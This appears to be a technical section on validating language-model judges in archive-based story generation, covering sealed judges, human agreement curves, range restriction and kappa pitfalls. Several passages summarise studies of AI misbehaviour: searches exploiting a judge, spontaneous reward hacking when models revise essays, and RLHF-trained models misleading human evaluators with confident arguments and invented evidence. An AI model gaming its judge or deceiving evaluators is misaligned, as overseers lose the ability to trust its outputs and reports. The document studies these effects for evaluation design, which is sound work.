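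Later accounts are more mixed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still takes the 2019 results as reassuring, while *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with large differences between public and private scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* demonstrates deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, but does not show how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Small sets are also used heavily. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

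Most of the reassuring evidence comes from large test sets with reliable labels. A story archive may have only 20 elites and a fallible judge, and would then lack both protections.

### How tuning uses up human labels

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment. It is one practitioner's account, based on single runs with one family of models, and its code is not public. In the case from the first section, where a judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision, the prompt change had added a standard preamble to every explanation, full of terms the judge scored highly.

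In a second case, Wahi tuned a judge's prompt to match engineers' ratings of code. The judge matched the human score on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80%), but on only 28 of all 54 directories in the benchmark (51.9%). It therefore matched on 16 of the 39 directories not used for tuning (41%).

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers scored only the 15 directories, and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so the source of the labels also changed. Matching 12 out of 15 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 52% to 96%. The 51.9% may be slightly high, because it was the best of six rounds on the same 54 directories, three matches ahead of the next best.

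Even so, the case shows how human labels stop being an independent test of a judge once they are used to tune it. Before tuning, the 15 human scores could show how well the judge agreed with engineers. Wahi then kept the changes that improved agreement on those scores, so a high match rate afterwards partly reflected the tuning. The labels are still correct and useful for further tuning, but measuring agreement requires new ones. The benchmark had no unused human labels, because the same 15 scores had also calibrated the model that labelled everything else.

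The same problem affects the 200 human-rated pilot stories from the previous section. If the designers use them to choose among three equally good held-out judges, the chosen judge's estimated share of missed error will be about 0.05 too low on average.

### A monitoring judge and a sealed judge

Designers can't avoid acting on what they measure, and they shouldn't try to, since an alarm is useless if nobody responds to it. They can instead use two judges outside the search, much as Kaggle uses two scores:

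1. Before the search, choose a monitoring judge and a sealed judge whose errors differ from each other's and from the search judge's. Record and calibrate both as for any held-out judge.
2. Score every checkpoint with the monitoring judge. Use its scores freely to stop the search, compare runs or repair the search judge, and log each decision.
3. Fix the final archive, the comparison to make and the way to report it.
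4. Have the sealed judge score the initial and final archives in one shuffled batch. Report the result, whatever it is.

Suppose the monitoring judge scores 20 equally good runs and gives the highest-scoring one a mean of 7.09. A sealed judge with unrelated errors should give that run about 6.9. If the two judges' errors have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, about half of the inflation remains and the sealed score will be near 7.0. Because the sealed judge scores only two archives, the designers can afford a more expensive model or several calls per story.

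Wahi's system keeps its held-out cases partly separate from the search. It splits the test cases once, hides the held-out ones from every component that writes or grades prompts, and reports a single held-out pass rate after each iteration. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, a net gain of two held-out cases. Seeing this score after every iteration can still influence when people stop or which version they keep, so the holdout works as a monitor rather than a fully independent test.

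The sealed judge gives an independent result only once. If its score disappoints the designers and they return to the search, it becomes another monitoring judge, and the next final archive needs a new sealed judge. The same rule applies to human ratings, so the designers should set aside some stories for raters to score only after every choice is final.

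## Measuring judge–human agreement across generations

Human ratings can expose an error that the search judge and the held-out judge share, because people may not make it. But ratings of the final archive alone don't show whether the search judge got worse during the search. If it picks the story people prefer in only 55% of pairs from the final archive, it may have done no better on the first generation. An agreement curve shows whether agreement fell by plotting a measure of it against generation, using human ratings of stories from several checkpoints.

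### Collecting the ratings

1. At each checkpoint, draw cells at random. From each, take the elite and a few recent candidates with low, middle and high judge scores. Keep the boundaries between these score bands the same throughout.
2. Remove anything that reveals a story's generation or score, and mix several generations in every rating session.
3. Give each story to at least two raters, who work independently.
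4. Add the same fixed set of stories, perhaps 20, to every session.
5. Score all the stories afresh with the search judge, and keep both sets of numbers away from the search.

Elites alone would make a poor sample, because late in a run nearly all of them have high scores. Fixed score bands let the designers compare stories with similar judge scores from different generations. If people give a mean rating of 7.2 to stories from generation 25 that the judge scored between 7 and 8, but only 5.9 to stories in the same band from generation 100, then similar judge scores correspond to worse stories later in the run.

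To estimate an average over all candidates, the designers have to weight each band by its actual share of the candidates. If the judge overrates stories by 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 points in the three bands, and the bands hold 10%, 20% and 70% of the candidates, the average overrating is 1.52 points. Weighting the bands equally would give 0.9.

Mixing generations keeps changes in the raters from distorting the curve. If people score generation 0 in the first week and generation 100 in the last, a change in their standards will look like a change in the stories. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), auditors checked human reviewers' verdicts over 138 daily readings. The reviewers' net detection rate (the share of real problems they caught minus the share of sound cases they wrongly flagged) rose by 0.11 to 0.16. These reviewers were getting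 feedback, so raters without it may change less, or in another direction.

Designers who collect ratings during the run can't mix in generations that don't exist yet, so they use the fixed stories to compare sessions. If those stories average 5.4 in the first session and 5.1 in the third, the raters have become stricter by 0.3, and the designers can add 0.3 to the third session's ratings. This works only if the raters have become stricter about all stories. Someone who has read the same plot twist 30 times may start to mark down only the stories that contain it, and a fixed set without that twist won't reveal the change. Raters may also remember a repeated story and give it their old rating, so ordinary stories work better in the fixed set than striking ones.

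The raters' instructions also affect what the curve measures. If raters use the judge's rubric, the curve shows whether the judge applies it as people do. If they instead rate how good the story is overall, the curve also shows whether the rubric leaves something out.

### What each measure asks

For each story, let s be the judge's score and h the mean human rating, both on the same scale. The signed gap is the mean of s − h over the stories. It is the same as the earlier score gap, except that human ratings replace the held-out judge's scores. It is negative if the judge rates the stories lower than people do on average.

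Pairwise agreement within a cell is the share of story pairs for which the judge and the raters prefer the same story. This measure is closest to the comparison the search makes. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. The designers can use random pairs of recent candidates or, as with the held-out judge, pair each elite with the story it replaced. In the second case, agreement is the share of replacements that people endorse.

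Rank correlation compares two orderings of the whole sample. For n stories without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a story's rank by judge score and its rank by human rating. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The designers should subtract each cell's mean first, since an offset between cells lowers the correlation without changing any winner.

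Weighted kappa measures how close the ratings are compared with chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

With the usual squared weights, observed disagreement is the mean of (s − h)². The chance level is the same mean after pairing every judge score with every human rating, whichever stories they belong to. Written out, this becomes

κ = 2·Cov(s, h) / (Var(s) + Var(h) + gap²),

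so a constant gap lowers kappa even when the two orderings are identical.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but its chance level comes from pairing any two ratings in the pool, no matter who gave them. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Designers can compute it for the human raters alone and again with the judge included, to see whether the judge could replace one of them.

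To compare the measures, suppose judge scores and human ratings each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6. In one case, the search inflates every judge score by 2.3 points. In another, the average judge score stays accurate, but the judge can no longer tell the stories apart.

| Measure | Question | At the start | Every story overrated by 2.3 | Judge can't tell stories apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
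| Signed gap | How far does the judge overrate the stories? | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Pairwise agreement within a cell | Would people keep the same story? | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Rank correlation | Does the judge order the stories as people do? | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa | Are the two ratings closer than chance? | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Could the judge replace a human rater? | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0 |

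If the judge overrates every story by the same amount, the search still picks winners as well as before, and only the reported scores are wrong. If the judge can't tell stories apart, the signed gap between judge and human scores is zero, but the search selects at random with respect to quality. Kappa and alpha fall in both cases, but the signed gap and pairwise agreement together can distinguish them.

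*PROBE* (2026) shows why the direction of a judge's errors matters. Two annotators and a language-model judge decided whether AI agents had broken a policy. The judge matched the human verdict on 82 of 207 cases, which works out to an unweighted kappa of about 0.08. The judge was too harsh. It reported violations in 77% of cases, compared with 20% for the humans, and 121 of its 125 errors were false alarms. Kappa alone doesn't show the direction of the errors, so in an archive, a judge that became too harsh could produce the same kappa as one that the search had learned to exploit.

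Agreement also depends heavily on the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the rank correlation between a language-model judge and the average of three raters was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for building acronyms. So an agreement curve may fall just because the search fills harder cells late in the run, which is another reason to compare only cells that were full at every checkpoint.

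Each point on the curve needs a fair human benchmark. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), three annotators compared 120 pairs of outputs. Any two of them agreed 79.0% of the time, and the judge agreed with the majority 81.0% of the time, which the researchers consider on par with people. But a majority of three is less noisy than one person, so it is easier to agree with. If all the pairs were equally hard, a fourth annotator of the same skill would match the majority about 85% of the time. If half the pairs were obvious and the rest hard, the figure would be about 81%. Comparing the judge with one annotator at a time avoids this problem.

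### Quality and cell assignment

When the judge also assigns each story to a cell, the raters should do the same, and agreement on these assignments should be plotted as a separate curve. Unweighted kappa suits unordered types, such as haiku and sonnet, because it counts every mismatch equally. On an ordered axis, such as horror to romance, weighted kappa gives a smaller penalty when the judge and rater choose neighbouring cells. Few people could tell 20 grades of horror apart, so the designers will usually have to merge cells into broader categories.

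People may agree on one kind of question and not on another. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) had three annotators compare the outputs of two systems on 14 shared prompts. Their kappa was 0.720 for creativity, 0.417 for diversity and −0.167 for quality. The negative value may be noise, given so few prompts, but the researchers dropped quality from the human comparison and relied on automatic scores instead, so those scores were not tested against human judgments of quality.

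The two kinds of agreement need not change together. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports an experiment that added eight worked examples to the prompts that assign stories to genres. People rated the resulting stories higher (4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.43) but agreed with the judge's genre labels only 57% of the time, down from 80%.

### The QDAIF human study

The main human study in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* covered 28 experiments, including baselines and four runs that used an embedding model as the judge. The researchers took five texts from each experiment, and two of the six annotators read each text, making 280 annotations. The texts were elites from the end of a run, taken from cells 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19 of the 20 along the axis of types, or from the nearest filled cells.

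The annotators saw the texts without scores or sources. They rated quality from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and fit to the topic, and chose one of three categories, such as romance, horror or neither. Their quality ratings differed by 0.9 points on average. They differed by two points in 15% of cases and by three in 5%.

To compare these ratings with the judge's scores, the researchers divided the texts into score bands containing similar numbers of texts. Mean human ratings rose with the judge's score and were already generally high at 0.8. In the top band, which spanned only 0.995 to 1, the judge's score no longer correlated with human ratings of quality.

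On categories, the judge agreed with an individual annotator 73% of the time, as often as two annotators agreed. If everyone used the three labels in the proportions that the sampled cells suggest (40%, 20% and 40%), chance agreement would be 36%, and 73% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.58. The judge's agreement rose to 82% on texts where both annotators chose the same label, and to 95% where that label wasn't the neutral one. The last two figures describe easier texts, since the annotators had already agreed on them.

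The study also computed a human QD-score, which sums the mean quality rating of each category an annotator found among the five texts and divides the total by the maximum of 15. Five perfect stories that all read as horror would score 0.33.

Runs that started without hand-written seed examples did much worse with people:

| Start | How the search varies its prompt | Mean human rating | Human QD-score | Judge–human agreement on category |
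| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed examples | Changes all the examples | 3.90 | 0.772 | 83% |
| Seed examples | Changes one example at a time | 3.80 | 0.763 | 80% |
| No seed examples | Changes all the examples | 2.23 | 0.383 | 60% |
| No seed examples | Changes one example at a time | 2.80 | 0.540 | 70% |

With the standard method, which changes all the examples, the judge's QD-scores did not differ clearly between seeded and unseeded starts, although people rated the texts 1.7 points apart. In the opinion-writing task, the unseeded texts from this method repeated phrases such as "Here is a random opinion piece", which sound like the generator's prompt. In one exception to the pattern, unseeded opinion pieces got 4.3 and seeded ones got 3.7 when the search changed one example at a time.

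In two other comparisons, the judge and the annotators disagreed. In a separate test, archives built with a 70-billion-parameter generator ended with a lower QD-score than those built with a 13-billion-parameter one, but people rated their stories higher (4.03 compared with 3.43). Repeated sampling from a fixed prompt, without search, had a human QD-score of 0.767 and a mean rating of 4.13, compared with 0.772 and 3.90 for the full method. When the judge did the scoring, however, the full method's lead was significant. Human QD-scores count only three categories, so they may miss some of the archive's advantage in filling 20 cells.

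Each row of the table rests on 15 texts, five from each of three tasks. The annotators were co-authors and colleagues who knew the hoped-for result, even if they didn't know which method produced each text. All the models date from 2023, and a current judge might remain reliable at higher scores. The study reports agreement by score band, not by generation. Because the bands pool texts from different methods and tasks, part of the correlation may come from the judge recognising a weak method, which is easier than choosing between two similar stories in the same cell.

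### Essays revised round after round

Human scores at successive stages do exist for a simpler process. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a language model judged the essay and gave written feedback, and a second copy revised the essay in response. The experiment had four versions, in which the writer and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. This gave 92 series of revisions for GPT-3.5 and another 92 for GPT-4.

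The researchers hired 23 human raters through the freelancing platform Upwork, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a humanities teaching job. The raters first passed a trial on essays of known quality. They used the judge's rubric, scoring style, depth, detail and conventions (grammar and punctuation) from 1 to 10 before giving an overall score. Three raters scored each essay. The researchers shuffled the essays and never gave a rater two from the same series. This rule would also suit an archive, where stories descend from one another.

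With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the raters'. In the last round, the raters' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Pan and colleagues show the divergence in charts but give no number for its size. With GPT-4, the divergence was smaller, and the raters' scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose later.

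The scores for separate criteria show where GPT-3.5 went wrong. Conventions was the only criterion on which both the judge's and the human raters' scores kept rising. On style, depth and detail, the human scores levelled off after one round or declined towards the end. An overall score would average out these differences, so designers who use a rubric should plot a separate curve for each criterion.

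The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones probably had a cause specific to this set-up. When Pan and colleagues had the same model score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. It was clear when both saw the same number, and larger with three rounds than with one. Most archive judges read one story at a time, so they resemble the judge that didn't see earlier rounds. The finding applies more directly to searches that pass the judge's feedback and earlier drafts back and forth.

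The experiment also involved no selection, because each revision replaced the previous one whatever its score. The human scores therefore show what happens when a model follows its judge's advice, but not how fast an archive accumulates exploits by keeping high-scoring entries.

### How much direct evidence exists

A short search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that collected human ratings at several generations of an archive search. The search was too narrow to rule one out. The nearest studies each lack something:

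- Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *StorySpark*, evolved premises for stories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the candidates during the search, and GPT-5.2, which took no part in it, rated the finished premises. People rated only finished premises, too. The search keeps a changing set of partial premises instead of one elite per cell, but it is close enough to an archive that ratings from intermediate stages would have been informative.
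- *ARISE-RL* (2026) trained a model over three rounds of evolving questions, then compared its judge with the majority of three annotators on 50 final responses for each of two benchmarks. They agreed 82.3% and 77.9% of the time. Without the same measurement before training, nobody can tell whether those figures are a decline.
- Wahi measured a judge's match with reference labels over six rounds, but the judge's prompt changed between rounds while the code it assessed stayed the same.
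- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has human labels from successive stages of an automated search for prompts that make a model produce harmful output. Neither the harmfulness of the output, as people rated it, nor the judges' accuracy showed a consistent trend.

The prompt search comes closest to providing a real agreement curve, but its judges performed close to chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The result also may not apply to judging stories, which is a different task from judging harmfulness.

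Existing archive runs could supply some of the missing data. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* includes sample texts from successive iterations and describes how they changed. Runs without seed examples often began with texts containing stray titles and web addresses. These became less common in several runs but persisted in others because the judge failed to penalise them. Nobody has published ratings of these texts by generation, but people could still rate them blind, and could do the same with saved checkpoints from any other search.

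## Why agreement curves mislead

Suppose designers rate stories at every checkpoint, and the correlation between their ratings and the judge's scores falls from 0.70 to 0.28. The search may have learned to exploit the judge, but the same fall can happen when the judge is exactly as good as it was at the start. Exploits can also spread through an archive while the correlation stays level.

### A narrower range of scores

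An early archive contains broken stories as well as good ones, and almost any judge will agree with people about which are which. After 100 generations, nearly all the stories may be competent. The judge's errors are the same size as before, but the stories now differ so little in quality that those errors can change their ranking.

To calculate the size of this effect, let r be the initial correlation and u the later spread of the judge's scores divided by their initial spread. All variances are in units of the initial variance of the human ratings.

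1. Draw the straight line that best predicts the human ratings from the judge's scores. It accounts for r² of the variance, and the remaining 1 − r² is scatter around the line.
2. Shrink the spread of the judge's scores by the factor u. The variance along the line becomes r²u², while the scatter stays at 1 − r².
3. The square of the new correlation is the line's share of the total, r²u² / (1 − r² + r²u²).

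Taking the square root gives

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If r = 0.70, the correlation falls to 0.44 when the spread halves (u = 0.5) and to about 0.28 when it shrinks to 30% of its original value (u = 0.3).

Psychologists call this range restriction and know it from admission tests, where they can compare test scores with later grades only for the applicants who got in. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which runs the other way:

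r = (r′/u) / √(1 − r′² + r′²/u²).

Both formulas assume that the relationship is linear over the whole range and that the scatter is equally wide at every score. A judge that gives almost the same score to everything above a certain quality would violate these assumptions. According to Pfaffel and colleagues, corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when the assumptions fail. The lack of correlation in the top score band of the QDAIF study may be partly due to the band's very narrow range.

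The same thing happens to automatic measures outside language models. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) divided audio recordings into bands by human quality rating and found that correlations within a band could differ considerably from those over the whole set.

A fixed-range sample takes the same number of stories from each score band at every checkpoint. The spread of scores then hardly changes, so a fall in the correlation needs an explanation other than a change in spread.

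The line relating human ratings to judge scores provides a second check. If only the range of judge scores has narrowed, the line's slope and the scatter around it should be the same as before. Suppose that at generation 0, when the judge scores one story a point higher than another, people rate it 0.7 points higher on average, but at generation 100 they rate it only 0.2 points higher. Then the judge's scores have become less informative, whatever their range.

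### Why elites make agreement look worse

Elites have a narrow range of scores because the search selected for high scores. Selection also creates a relationship between quality and error. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated 1,000 applicants with unrelated test scores and school grades, and admitted the 20% with the highest sums. Among those admitted, test scores and grades had a correlation of −0.71, because anyone with a low value on one needed a high value on the other.

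A judge's score is the sum of a story's quality and the judge's error. A story can become an elite by being good or by being overrated, so among elites, the best stories tend to be the least overrated.

In the earlier model, where quality has a standard deviation of 1 and each of three errors has a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge's score correlates with quality at 0.76 over all candidates. If 100 such candidates compete for each of many similar cells, the standard deviation of the winning scores across cells is only 0.43 times that of individual scores, and the range formula gives a correlation of 0.44 between winning scores and quality. A curve that starts with random candidates and ends with elites would show this fall even if no exploit had spread.

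Fresh scores complicate the correction. The search selects on the recorded score, z, but the designers compare human ratings, h, with a new score, s. In the model, the elites' fresh scores correlate with quality at 0.49. The simple correction raises this only to 0.67, because it assumes that the search selected on the fresh scores. Pfaffel and colleagues also give a formula for indirect selection. Let k be the variance of z over all candidates divided by its variance among the elites, minus 1. Then

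r = (r_sh + k·r_zs·r_zh) / √((1 + k·r_zs²)(1 + k·r_zh²)),

where the correlations on the right come from the elites. This recovers the full 0.76. In the simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues, the simple formula came out 0.10 too low on average when 20% of applicants got in and 0.14 too low when 10% did.

Filtering by human opinion has a similar effect. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) shows that selecting on the outcome can also change a correlation. Designers select on the outcome when they discard unreadable stories before the rating session. If they discard many at generation 0 and none at generation 100, the agreement values for those two generations aren't comparable.

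### When almost every story passes

Some designers ask only whether a story is acceptable. As the archive improves, most stories pass, and kappa can fall sharply while raw agreement stays the same. If the judge and the raters each accept a share p of the stories, they would disagree by chance on 2p(1 − p) of them. Kappa is 1 minus their actual disagreement divided by this chance disagreement. As p approaches 1, chance disagreement shrinks, so the same actual disagreement gives a lower kappa.

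The table shows three sets of 100 stories, each with 90% raw agreement.

| Share each accepts | Both accept | Only the judge accepts | Only people accept | Both reject | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.05 |

In the last row, chance agreement is 90.5%, slightly above the observed 90%, so kappa is negative. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with naming this pattern the high-agreement, low-kappa paradox in 1990.

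Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when almost all items get the same rating, and recent studies of language-model judges have run into this problem repeatedly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared Gemini-3-Flash with human annotators at spotting rule violations by coding agents. Kappa was 0.85 for one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two others that almost never occurred in some of the tasks. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of the form of legal summaries, although the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that Krippendorff's alpha can drop for the same reason.

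Researchers sometimes replace kappa with measures that are less sensitive to skewed labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses raw agreement, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK, an adjusted kappa that equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. PABAK would be 0.80 in every row of the table, so it wouldn't show the weakness behind the low kappa in the last row. Designers looking for bad stories need to know that the judge and the raters each rejected five stories in that row, but none of the same ones.

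The safest course is to publish the four counts at each checkpoint. A fixed-range sample also helps, because it keeps the share of stories that the judge accepts roughly constant. Designers shouldn't change measures partway through a curve. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language-model judges and found that the share of exact matches exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 points on one benchmark and 10.2 on another.

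### Unreliable raters set a ceiling

Even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of its variance that would reappear if the same evaluators scored the same stories again. Noise adds to the variance of each set but not to the covariance between them, so

observed correlation = correlation without noise × √(judge's reliability × raters' reliability).

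With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the highest possible correlation is √0.54, or about 0.73. An observed 0.50 would then correspond to 0.68 without noise.

The ceiling changes with the number of raters. Averaging three raters who each have a reliability of 0.6 raises the reliability of the ratings to 0.82 and the ceiling to 0.86. If the designers use three raters per story at first and one later, the curve will fall for that reason alone.

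The ceiling on agreement also falls when the stories become more alike, because the noise stays the same while the real differences shrink. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses a formula that links the reliability R over the full range to the reliability r in a narrower one: R = 1 − u²(1 − r). If the spread of both the judge's scores and the human ratings falls to 80% of what it was (u = 0.8), the raters' reliability drops from 0.6 to 0.375, the judge's from 0.9 to 0.84, and the ceiling from 0.73 to 0.56. The loss from range restriction already includes this drop, because the raters' noise is part of the scatter around the regression line.

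To detect a change in the ceiling on judge–human agreement, designers can plot it alongside the agreement between human raters. If both curves fall together, the stories have probably become harder to tell apart. If only judge–human agreement falls, the judge is the more likely cause.

A judge may even agree with people more than they agree with one another. Two raters who value the same things and each have a reliability of 0.6 will correlate at 0.6, while a judge with a reliability of 0.9 could correlate at 0.73 with either of them. *Beyond correlation* (2024), a study of automatic evaluation, likewise finds that machine–human agreement can look better than human–human agreement when people are unsure of their labels. So a judge that exceeds human–human agreement has only been shown to be more consistent than a single rater, and a consistent judge can still have a large repeatable error.

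### A changing mix of cells

Overall agreement can fall even if agreement within each cell stays the same, because a search often fills the easy cells first. Suppose the judge picks the story people prefer in 80% of pairs from easy cells and 60% of pairs from hard ones. At generation 25, 80% of the pairs come from easy cells, so overall agreement is 76%. At generation 100, only 40% do, so overall agreement is 68%.

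The reverse can hide a real decline. Suppose that the sample starts with 40% easy pairs and ends with 80%, while agreement falls by five points in both kinds of cell:

| | Generation 25 | Generation 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of pairs from easy cells | 40% | 80% |
| Agreement in easy cells | 80% | 75% |
| Agreement in hard cells | 60% | 55% |
| Overall agreement | 68% | 71% |
| Agreement with a fixed half-and-half mix | 70% | 65% |

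Overall agreement rises by three points even though the judge gets worse everywhere. Re-weighting both checkpoints to the same mix of cells, as in the last row, shows the decline. Designers should choose the mix before they see the results, because it can change the size of the decline when some cells fall more than others. They should also plot newly filled cells on a separate curve.

### Exploits that leave agreement unchanged

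An exploit that raises every score by the same amount does not change correlation or pairwise agreement. While the exploit is spreading, only some stories have it, and the uneven increases in score lower the correlation. The agreement curve can therefore dip and then recover once every story has the exploit.

Suppose the judge's scores and the human ratings each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6, and an exploit adds 2.3 points to a story's score regardless of its quality. If a share p of the stories contains the exploit, the variance of the judge's scores grows by p(1 − p) × 2.3². The correlation then becomes 0.6/√(1 + 5.29p(1 − p)).

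| Share of stories with the exploit | Correlation with people | Signed gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 2.3 |

The signed gap rises throughout, but someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the judge got worse for a while and then improved.

Averaging agreement across cells can hide an exploit that works in only a few of them. If agreement falls from 70% to 30% in two of 20 cells, the judge now chooses the worse story more often than chance in those two cells, but the mean falls only to 66%. A rise of about four and a half points in the other 18 cells would offset the drop completely.

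Comparing results cell by cell reveals such a failure, but the worst of 20 noisy figures will look bad by luck alone. Designers can use a first batch of ratings to find suspicious cells, then test those cells with a new batch.

### Easy differences between cells

A horror story and a haiku never compete for the same cell, but ranking them correctly still raises a judge's correlation with human ratings across all the stories.

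Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how far this can mislead. The study used 5,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Llama models of two sizes produced four answers to each prompt, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The study compared these scores with a reference score stored with each answer, which Landesberg calls a proxy for true quality.

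Over all the answers, the judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. To see what this meant for selection, Landesberg let the judge pick one answer per prompt and computed

recovery = (mean quality of the judge's picks − mean quality of random picks) / (mean quality of the best answers − mean quality of random picks).

A judge that always picks the best answer gets 100%, and one that picks at random gets 0%. GPT-5 got 21.0%. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

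The explanation lies in how the scores vary. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation splits into two parts,

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within.

With r_within at 0.27, the second part contributes only about 0.06 to the overall correlation. If the judge lost all ability to rank answers to the same prompt, the overall correlation would fall only from 0.47 to about 0.41, but recovery would fall to zero. In an archive, cells take the place of prompts, so a pooled agreement curve could stay nearly flat while selection within cells became worthless.

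Ties made things worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg broke ties at random, whereas in an archive they favour the existing elite.

A smaller test on 500 of the prompts found the same pattern with five other judges:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
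| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A better judge narrows the problem considerably, but no judge did as well within prompts as overall.

Landesberg also found that adding deliberately bad answers to the data raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge got no better at ranking similar answers. An early archive is full of bad stories that make comparisons easy, so the agreement curve will fall as they disappear. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) similarly argues that when automatic scores for summaries correlate highly with human ratings, it is often because they separate very good systems from very poor ones.

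The other result is that rescaling the judges' scores to match the reference scale more closely, without changing their order, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. If designers recalibrate the judge halfway through a run, agreement may appear to improve even though the judge would choose the same winners.

The setting closest to an archive was a pilot in which one model wrote all four answers. The correlation was 0.70 overall but 0.29 within prompts, and recovery was only 2.2%. However, the pilot used only 24 prompts, and its reference was a stronger language model. All these experiments also involve one choice per prompt, so they show how misleading a pooled correlation can be at a single moment. An archive makes thousands of choices in sequence, which may change the judge's accuracy.

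The remedy is to compare stories within each cell, using recovery as well as pairwise agreement. Recovery gives more weight to larger mistakes, so choosing a story that is 3 points worse counts much more than choosing one that is 0.1 points worse.

Asking the judge to compare two stories directly may reduce ties. Direct comparison raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. But when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers, the judges did worse than when they scored each answer separately, so designers should test the change on their own material first.

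### When people are misled too

All of these checks treat human ratings as the standard. If the search finds something that both the judge and the raters overrate, agreement stays high and the signed gap stays near zero.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can have this effect on people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward meant to imitate human approval. The researchers applied it to two models with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

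People then assessed answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They could consult the passage or run the code, and they earned more for correct assessments. The researchers knew the right answers from readers who had no time limit and from full sets of program tests.

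| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The last column covers only cases that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise in approval. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators thought of. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently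 for its wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence.

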